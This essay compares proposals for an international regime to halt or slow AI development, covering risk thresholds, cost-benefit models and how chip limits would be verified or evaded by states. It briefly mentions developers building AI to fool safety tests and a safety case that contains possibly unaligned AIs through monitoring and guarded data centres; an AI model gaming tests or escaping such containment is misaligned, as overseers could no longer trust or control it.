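- **Halt:** governments build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere and eventually use them.
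- **US national project:** the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light touch:** private companies go on developing AI with little interference.
- **Threat of sabotage:** great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

They rated each one on four dangers:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
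|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but to succeed, the government would have to stay ahead, avoid a war with rivals who feared defeat, align a superintelligence in a hurry, use it to gain lasting dominance and then not abuse that power. Barnett and Scher think light-touch regulation would fail sooner. They expect adversaries to steal the models and companies to release others openly, and they doubt that defenders could keep up with biological weapons. They also doubt that governments would stay out once AI matters to national security.

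Sabotage, the most unusual option, would work only if projects were secure enough to keep out terrorists but not a rival state, which would need to be able to monitor and disrupt them. These conditions may hold while training takes many thousands of chips. If training came to need far fewer, a government might not find a rival's project in time.

The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and they favor the halt more than is apparent because the researchers rated a halt that holds. They mention the chance that it collapses or never starts only as "difficult to implement" in a separate list of drawbacks. Someone who thinks a halt has a 5% chance of happening could therefore agree with every rating in the table and still work on making the light-touch world safer.

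Barnett and Scher partly allow for this. They ask governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous projects worldwide if governments decide to. They don't ask for a halt now, since the political will is missing. A government that expects superintelligence in 2060, or worries mainly about terrorists, could also support an off switch.

### A halt or a verified slowdown

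Supporters of an international regime disagree about how far AI should be allowed to advance. MIRI's team wants to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also asks for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Miotti wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

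The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would keep improving until it could outdo top human experts in the mid-2030s, and developers would then pause. The pause could last indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others watched. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and life would still change quickly in the scenario, with economies almost doubling in a year and only 8% of Americans still in paid work by 2036 or 2037.

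Kokotajlo objects to a full shutdown mainly because it probably wouldn't last, and development would resume at full speed once it broke down. He also worries that if all the open projects stopped, a secret one would eventually make significant progress. If open projects continue, governments can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a secret one. And he thinks AI of roughly human ability is weak enough to control and strong enough to bring enormous benefits. He says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it proved more feasible and stable.

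Scher and colleagues don't trust anyone to stop AI development at the right point, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Once someone has trained such a model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would take much more intrusive inspection.

The slowdown also leaves a lot of risk. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and he thinks people who are very afraid of that should prefer the shutdown. So the AI 2040 plan is an ambitious international regime, but by its co-author's estimate it would not meet a high safety standard, in the sense of leaving very little risk. Kokotajlo supports it because he considers the alternatives worse.

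### Whether stopping is easier than regulating

Krueger thinks that stopping AI completely would be an easier way to bring the risk down to an acceptable level than regulating it with measures such as mandatory safety tests. The stop he has in mind is a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips. He is responding to people who often tell him that stopping AI is too hard and that governments should regulate it instead. In calling a stop easier, he deliberately leaves out the politics of getting governments to agree.

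If the United States and China instead agreed to allow some AI and forbid the rest, they would have to know where all the chips are while factories keep making more. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to believe that the Americans had really lost it. The two countries would also have to agree on which computations to permit. If they allowed only existing models, a country could still make those models more powerful by building better tools around them. If they allowed new models, they would need a shared test of safety. Each side would want tests that favour its own AI, and developers can build AI to fool particular tests.

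The agreement might also break down. If a country left while it still had its chips, it could train a stronger model in months or adapt an existing one in days, and its rival would have to decide very quickly whether to attack. If nobody had advanced chips or the factories to make them, the rival would probably have years to negotiate.

Krueger concludes that anyone who thinks a stop is too hard to enforce should expect subtler agreements to be even harder to enforce. One can consistently believe that no international regulation would slow AI much, that both a stop and subtler rules would work, or that only a stop would work. He leans towards the last view.

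He is persuasive about enforcement once a treaty is in force, since fewer permitted activities leave less to argue about. But most people who call stopping too hard are thinking of the politics, which he sets aside. His claim also depends on the words "acceptable level". A testing law that lowered the risk from 20% to 15% would be easier to achieve than dismantling the chip industry, and an incrementalist would welcome it.

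One reader of *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* objected that mandatory testing keeps development inside visible companies, while a ban leaves it to rogue developers and secret projects. The reader also thought that steadily stricter rules may be the best way to reach a stop. Scher and colleagues at MIRI don't go as far as Krueger either. They accept that a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build dangerous AI, but they would keep the chips, under inspection, so that people can go on using existing AI.

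### What a high standard means in numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark is that a reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The benchmark for a large, early release of radioactive material is once in 100,000 years. The Federal Aviation Administration expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight.

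Estimates for AI are in a different range. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower chance. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave an estimate of 20% that year. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10–25%. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" if governments don't change course.

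These numbers use different units. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which is a hundred times the benchmark for core damage at one reactor and a thousand times the one for a large release. But the United States has roughly 95 reactors, and if each only just met the core damage benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would also be about 1% a year. People accept this risk because core damage usually doesn't kill many people. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no known deaths. The comparison therefore depends as much on the number of victims as on the probability.

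One could try to account for this by setting a limit on expected deaths. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people means 0.01 expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills eight billion, keeping expected deaths at that level would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 800 billion. Nobody could demonstrate that an AI system meets this limit, so applied literally it would be a permanent ban.

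Supporters of a regime don't usually propose a figure like this. Tegmark wants developers to give a quantitative bound on the risk before they launch AGI, as regulators require for planes and reactors. He has also described standards in plainer terms, telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies shouldn't be able to sell AI that can teach terrorists to make biological weapons, or release AI that could overthrow the government (openparliament.ca). MIRI's draft has no number either. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

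This vagueness is reasonable. As Karnofsky pointed out, nobody has the kind of data on future AI that regulators have on reactors, so the AI estimates are opinions. In practice, a high standard mostly requires developers to produce evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### When a risk limit and a cost-benefit test disagree

A risk limit is based on how likely a catastrophe is, while a cost-benefit test also includes what people would get in return for the risk, so the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

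Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a striking example. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, assumes that the average living person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone then died at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, that would become about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it now raises life expectancy if

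(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. At a 10% risk, people could expect 1,260 more years on average and would come out far ahead. A regulator with a limit of one in a million would forbid it without looking at the 1,260 years at all.

The tests can also conflict in the other direction. A system with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone would meet that limit, but the expected loss of about 800 lives would outweigh the benefit of a slightly better chatbot.

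Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He argues that forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people already die every day. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the expected benefit. It would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

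### The cost of growth forgone

Delay also costs economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that growth could justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, published a later version in *American Economic Review: Insights* (2024). In his simplest model, society should keep running a powerful AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the added chance of extinction each year, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate that the AI makes possible. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Jones sets growth at 10% a year. With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6% and society should go ahead. With a yearly risk of 2%, it is 12% and society should stop at once. He made up both risks to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

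As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable and v rises, until the gamble is no longer worthwhile. How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

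Jones also considers AI that poses a one-time risk when society adopts it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, depending on whether AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
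| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% annual chance of dying raises the total discount to 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That gain justifies up to a 25% risk of losing everything.

So the case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on AI bringing medical advances that lengthen lives. Under this model, someone who expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived should be quite strict about safety unless γ is close to 1.

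### How long it is worth waiting

Supporters of a regime would reply that they want to delay superintelligence, and that building it today and never building it are not the only options. In Bostrom's fuller model, which allows for delay, the danger is assumed to fall by some percentage each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes. Under this model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths from other causes during that year.

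If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting 9.4 years and launching when the risk is about 19%. In the same model, a regulator with a 1% limit would wait about 37 years, and one with a limit of one in a million would wait about 125 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the paper recommends waiting only eight months.

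These answers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk begins at 50% but falls by only 1% of its value each year, the basic model recommends launching immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If people also discount the future by 3% a year, it recommends waiting 29 years. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. Houlden corrected the results in 2025 after finding an error in the code, and the corrected version favours a pause for some values.

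Bostrom's model also seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die late in life, so the actual rate is lower. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. Using that rate would lengthen the eight-month delay to several years.

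The actual death rate also gives a rough way to judge a halt. If superintelligence would otherwise have ended all ordinary deaths at once, each year of delay has to remove about 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk to save as many living people as die because of the delay. Removing a 10% risk would justify a halt of about 13 years, and a 30-year halt would have to remove about 23 points. The "decades" that MIRI's team has in mind are therefore hard to defend on a 10% estimate if one counts only people alive today. Krueger's claim in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, that getting rid of advanced chips is clearly worth it to avoid a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, also needs further argument.

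Counting future generations could justify a high safety standard. Bostrom leaves them out but says they matter to the overall answer. If one counts everyone who might ever live, ordinary deaths during a delay matter very little, and the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs AI risk against this background risk. If the background risk is 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure) and AI risk begins at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years, which leaves an AI risk of just under 1%. That is close to what MIRI's team asks for. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

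Not every model that values future generations implies that the acceptable risk is small. In Jones's model, concern for future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and a planner who shared their view would accept less risk.

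Bostrom and Scher's team at MIRI also disagree about when a pause does the most good. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours building it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before launch. Scher's team wants to stop before anyone trains such a system, because running it could cause a catastrophe or greatly speed up AI development even before launch. Bostrom's advice depends on someone being able to contain the system safely and refrain from using it.

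### Whether a regime would entrench power

Governments could abuse a body powerful enough to stop AI everywhere. MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge at first, which might worry people who live in neither country or distrust either government. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium even under the halt they prefer.

Supporters reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence, Scher and colleagues expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Kokotajlo argues that a slowdown makes dictatorship less likely because it gives rivals time to catch up, whereas a six-month lead could become an overwhelming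 advantage when AI is rapidly improving itself. He adds that open research makes it harder to build secret loyalties into a model.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander rejects critics' description of the AI 2040 plan's chip rules as an "Orwellian dystopia". He explains that the rules are meant to let America and China each know where all the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. Tracking expensive chips in large data centres is very different from watching what people do at home. Some specialists still doubt that inspectors could identify dangerous uses of those chips without intruding on ordinary users' privacy.

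The objection becomes stronger the longer a regime lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for ten years, developers would need about 59,000 times less computation, and ordinary computers might eventually become dangerous. MIRI's team doesn't want governments to monitor ordinary computers, so the draft would restrict research into better algorithms. This would protect most people's privacy, but it would mean interviewing and tracking thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, possibly for decades.

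## How an international regime would set limits and check compliance

Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, governments would struggle to enforce a treaty that limited abilities directly. The two most detailed proposals for a regime, the MIRI draft agreement and the AI 2040 plan, rely mainly on controlling compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, argues that this could work because inspectors can measure compute and only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

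Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The usual yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs about 10^15 of these operations a second.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Countries that joined would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so these countries would also give up activities that bring it materially closer. If someone trained a model above the draft's limits without permission, the other parties would assume the aim was superintelligence.

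The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips come from, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

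The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need permission. They must show the technical body their code and data and use only training techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.
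- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Post-training, the further training of a finished model, would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't take those models back, but they could limit how much people improve them by restricting post-training. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses that need further study.

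Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility if the chips share a building, have a fast connection or work on the same task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities, submit a register of their locations and serial numbers, and then update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice.

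Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy these chips, which would give them a reason to join.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research. Work on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general. American and Chinese officials would interview and track researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

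If a country suspected a secret site in another country, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model here, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The Chinese and US governments would also gather their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned, which would partly make up for the weakness created by the veto.

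A country suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. It would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the danger was over, and the other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

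The council needs consensus, so it couldn't punish either founding member. The main restraint on each would be the other's threat to act alone, and both have nuclear weapons. Whether they would accept such a clause is a political question, but the draft has no other way to stop either from openly breaking the rules.

A country could leave the regime with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

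The agreement would have no end date, and its articles set no condition for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues separately suggest requiring a proven science of alignment, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop more advanced AI carefully. Under the draft's amendment rules, both the United States and China would have to agree before anyone could proceed.

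### The AI 2040 plan

In the AI 2040 plan, the two governments hurriedly agree on a crude stopgap and later replace it with a mature system, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an employee of the evaluation group METR. Under the stopgap, each country declares its AI chips and all new training stops while the governments negotiate.

The two countries then take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. *Introducing Plan A* reports that the planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through customer records, and that the monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would later add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

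Data centres that train models would publish logs of everything they do, including the design of each model and the methods used to align it, while those that serve customers would stay private. According to the METR employee's essay, anyone could see almost anything a company's own researchers can see, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain secret.

Kokotajlo prefers public logs to relying on government auditors. If auditors visit once a month, a company can cheat between visits, and a small team of auditors might mistake dangerous training for safety research. Rival companies and foreign governments can read public logs as the work happens, and they have the skill and motive to spot violations. The METR employee supports the idea based on METR's experience writing a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question to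 the companies in advance, the companies could redact what they had told it, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the evidence. Researchers working under these restrictions are unlikely to find a danger they hadn't already thought to ask about.

Under the plan, openness also spreads AI among many developers. Once the leaders publish their methods and nobody may use AI to improve AI at full speed, companies in other countries can catch up without a treaty body having to distribute models or decide who deserves them.

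The two governments would control the pace by setting a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raising it by the same amount at the same time. They would stop raising it for the pause at top-expert level. Their safety case for that period, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, doesn't assume that the AIs are aligned. It relies on security and monitoring, which would not contain a superintelligence. The AIs would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to human monitors.

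The AI Futures Project's plan is less clear about who decides that a system is safe enough. One critic calls it half a deal because it explains how governments would monitor each other and punish cheating but includes no procedure for agreeing on what to allow. The planners answer that the parties will discuss anything they dislike and perhaps ban it. If China wanted to raise the limit and the United States didn't, the principle that both move together would keep the limit where it is, but an impatient government might leave the deal. MIRI's draft has a clearer rule, but it achieves this by making almost everything that matters subject to two vetoes.

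Kokotajlo also warns that if countries keep building data centres, the added chips could bring them much closer to superintelligence. If the United States was a year away when the deal began in 2029, he says, it might be only a month away by 2033. The plan therefore includes a way to destroy the chips that each side has added since the deal. Each country's new chips could need a regular code from the other country to keep working. The countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. Kokotajlo would do both, since he thinks someone might find a way around the codes.

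### The proposals side by side

| | MIRI draft agreement | AI 2040 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress before AI can automate AI research | Slow progress so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 |
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus | Each government regulates its own companies; both raise the ceiling together |
| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22 | A ceiling on capability that rises over time |
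| Chips to declare | Every cluster larger than 16 H100s | About 98.5% of chips, mostly in large data centres |
| Research | Bans on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Open publication, with some effort to slow better algorithms |
| New chips | Production continues under monitoring, possibly with a yearly cap | Rapid growth, with a means for each side to destroy the other's new chips |
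| Cheating | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Public exposure, then destruction of new chips |
| When to proceed | Both countries agree to lift the limits; suggested conditions include proven alignment methods | Both countries agree that the next level is safe |

### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they work at 40% of their full speed. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so in that time the cluster can perform

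16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The table shows how long it would take to reach each of the draft's limits, or to match the training of some well-known models.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's limit for training without approval | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Draft's limit on post-training | 10^23 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 18 months |
| Draft's limit on all training | 10^24 | 5 years |
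| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 15 years |
| Grok 4 (2025, outside estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 years |

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their newest models took, but the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's. A small cluster clearly couldn't train a frontier model from scratch with present methods, but it could run one. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, which is enough for an open model with several hundred billion weights. A treaty that allowed such clusters would do little to prevent people from misusing models that are already public.

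The cluster could also break the limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues assume slightly higher utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. They calculate that the cluster would then need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which they consider too long to be practical for an illegal run. At that rate, it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks. Someone with $500,000 could therefore train an open model further than the draft allows without owning enough chips to have to register them.

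A larger hidden cluster is far more dangerous. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit on all training in seven hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months.

The AI 2040 plan would tolerate more hidden chips than MIRI's draft, because its visible projects only have to stay ahead of hidden ones, while MIRI's draft would fail if even one hidden project exceeded its fixed limit. Kokotajlo and his co-authors worked through a case in which China builds a secret data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports their estimate that a project with the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

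Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a hidden project could build superintelligence in two years should expect an open race to get there in a few months, because the leading companies have so much more compute than a hidden project would. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but the deal might still collapse, since a government that expected its rival to succeed in two years would have a strong motive to leave.

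### How inspectors would find chips and check their use

Chip tracking would begin with the supply chain, where a few companies dominate each important step. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them, and two or three firms supply most of the special memory that AI chips use. These companies' records would show how many chips exist, and sales records would show who first bought them. But the records can't show where every chip is now, because smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues.

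Satellites can find the largest sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips in a cluster of 100,000 need 70 megawatts, before cooling. A cluster that size needs large power lines and produces heat that is visible from above. Governments can already find data centres with about 10,000 H100s this way. But satellites can't detect sixteen H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

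Inspectors would have to visit suspicious buildings to look for data centres. When they found one, they would also need to know what its chips were doing. One simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference, the running of a finished model, so the chips could still serve customers but couldn't easily train a large model together. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the jobs an operator has declared to see whether the results match.

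The chips themselves could eventually do much of this by reporting their location and workload or shutting down on command. Existing chips have some security features that would help, but their owners can refuse to install new tracking software, and a government could probably defeat it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a state cheating in secret. They think fitting the mechanisms to existing chips could take another one or two years.

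Whistleblowers can reveal even a small project that leaves no visible trace. A secret project needs technicians, builders and researchers, any of whom might be frightened by what they are building. MIRI's draft would void any contract that stopped whistleblowers from speaking and offer them and their families asylum abroad. But these protections would help people at a closed military site only if they could first get a message out.

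| Method | What it can reveal | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Available, with gaps because of smuggling |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Sites with roughly 10,000 or more H100s | In use by governments |
| On-site inspection | What is in a building and what its operators are doing | Routine for nuclear facilities; no treaty requires it for AI |
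| Limits on connections and repeated workloads | Whether chips are training a new model | Possible in principle; still needs testing between rivals |
| On-chip mechanisms | Location and use, with remote shutdown | Not yet secure against a determined state |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden chips, training and research | Some national protection; no treaty offers asylum |

Methods for small clusters will also take time to work. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to its appendix, this could take until the second year for clusters close to that size. Scher and colleagues appear to accept this delay because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach the limit on all training, though it would reach the post-training limit much sooner.

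Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces research on verification to a 2020 paper and says researchers are now building and testing components. One goal is to let a company prove to outsiders that it is using its chips only for inference. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government speed up this work. AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A*, published the day after its AI 2040 plan, lists open questions about whether the plan is feasible.

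Some supporters think governments needn't wait. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. They would watch and question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use. Most AI companies already collect this information, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read it. These inspections would make it hard to run a forbidden project inside a declared company, but inspectors would still need chip tracking to find projects at undeclared sites.

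Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also finds workable ways to verify some agreements but sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Neither proposal tries to impose such rules, so a country could comply fully and still put existing AI into its drones.

### Better algorithms

Counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each one. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate MIRI's team cites, then in about seven years sixteen H100 chips could match Grok 4's training by running for one year. A sudden discovery could shorten that timeline. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own.

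MIRI's draft relies mainly on its research limits to prevent this. The technical body could also lower the compute thresholds if models trained below them became too capable, but lowering them far would require inspecting ordinary computers.

The AI 2040 plan is more exposed because it publishes research. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research would probably produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress by making most improvement come from larger training runs. The author was open to stricter rules but worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

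Another participant pointed out that secrecy would keep an extremely efficient algorithm from terrorists but wouldn't preserve the deal between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If American and Chinese officials supervised the research together and someone found such an algorithm, both governments would have it, and each could then run it on hidden chips.

The seriousness of the threat depends on the kind of progress that occurs. A defender of the plan in the same discussion said that about 90% of algorithmic progress helps only at large scale. If so, most of it would be useless on sixteen chips, and the seven-year figure above is far too short. But either proposal would be hard to sustain if someone found a new approach to AI that needed few chips from the start. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might pursue such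 an approach unnoticed.

### Training across many sites

A cheater could also split a large training run among small clusters. Ten clusters of sixteen H100s, costing about $5 million in total, could together exceed the draft's limit on all training in six months if the distance between them didn't slow the work. In practice it would slow it somewhat, but the method works. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

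MIRI's draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, however far apart they are, and bans research into better ways of linking distant chips. These rules make such a network illegal, but to find it, inspectors would still have to notice the chips being bought or hear about the network from someone involved.

The amount of hardware needed offers more protection against cheating. To match Grok 4's training in a year, a violator would need about 40,000 H100s in some 2,500 clusters, even if splitting the work among them didn't slow it down. A private group would struggle to buy and run that many chips without attracting attention. A government might manage it, since smugglers have already moved more chips than that into China. Both proposals therefore need to trace the chips that exist now, which gets harder as the number of untracked chips grows.

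### Deciding which research to forbid

Safety research and capability research often overlap. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers. This training made models better behaved and chatbots useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of customers. An official applying MIRI's draft would have had good reasons both to protect that work and to ban it.

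The draft acknowledges that its definition of AI may be too broad and would need narrowing to clearly exclude programs like spellcheckers. It leaves the hard cases to the technical body, which could revise the boundary and answer researchers' questions. It also argues that governments could achieve a lot by stopping the funding and publication of forbidden work, since most researchers want a legal job. This seems right for large projects, but less so for a lone researcher with a dangerous idea. Even an honest researcher might not know that an idea is forbidden until after having it.

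American courts could also block a ban on AI research. US law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to use this law to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech. A ban on AI research would affect many more people, and a challenge to it would probably reach the Supreme Court.

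The AI 2040 plan mostly doesn't have to define forbidden research in advance, because outsiders can see what a company is doing and object to a practice that looks dangerous, even if no rule mentions it. But objections must eventually lead to a decision, and the plan has no procedure for making one.

### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Companies and armies don't want a rival's inspectors to see their secrets. MIRI's draft would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. It would also allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This concession is reasonable, but a government planning to cheat would choose one of those sites.

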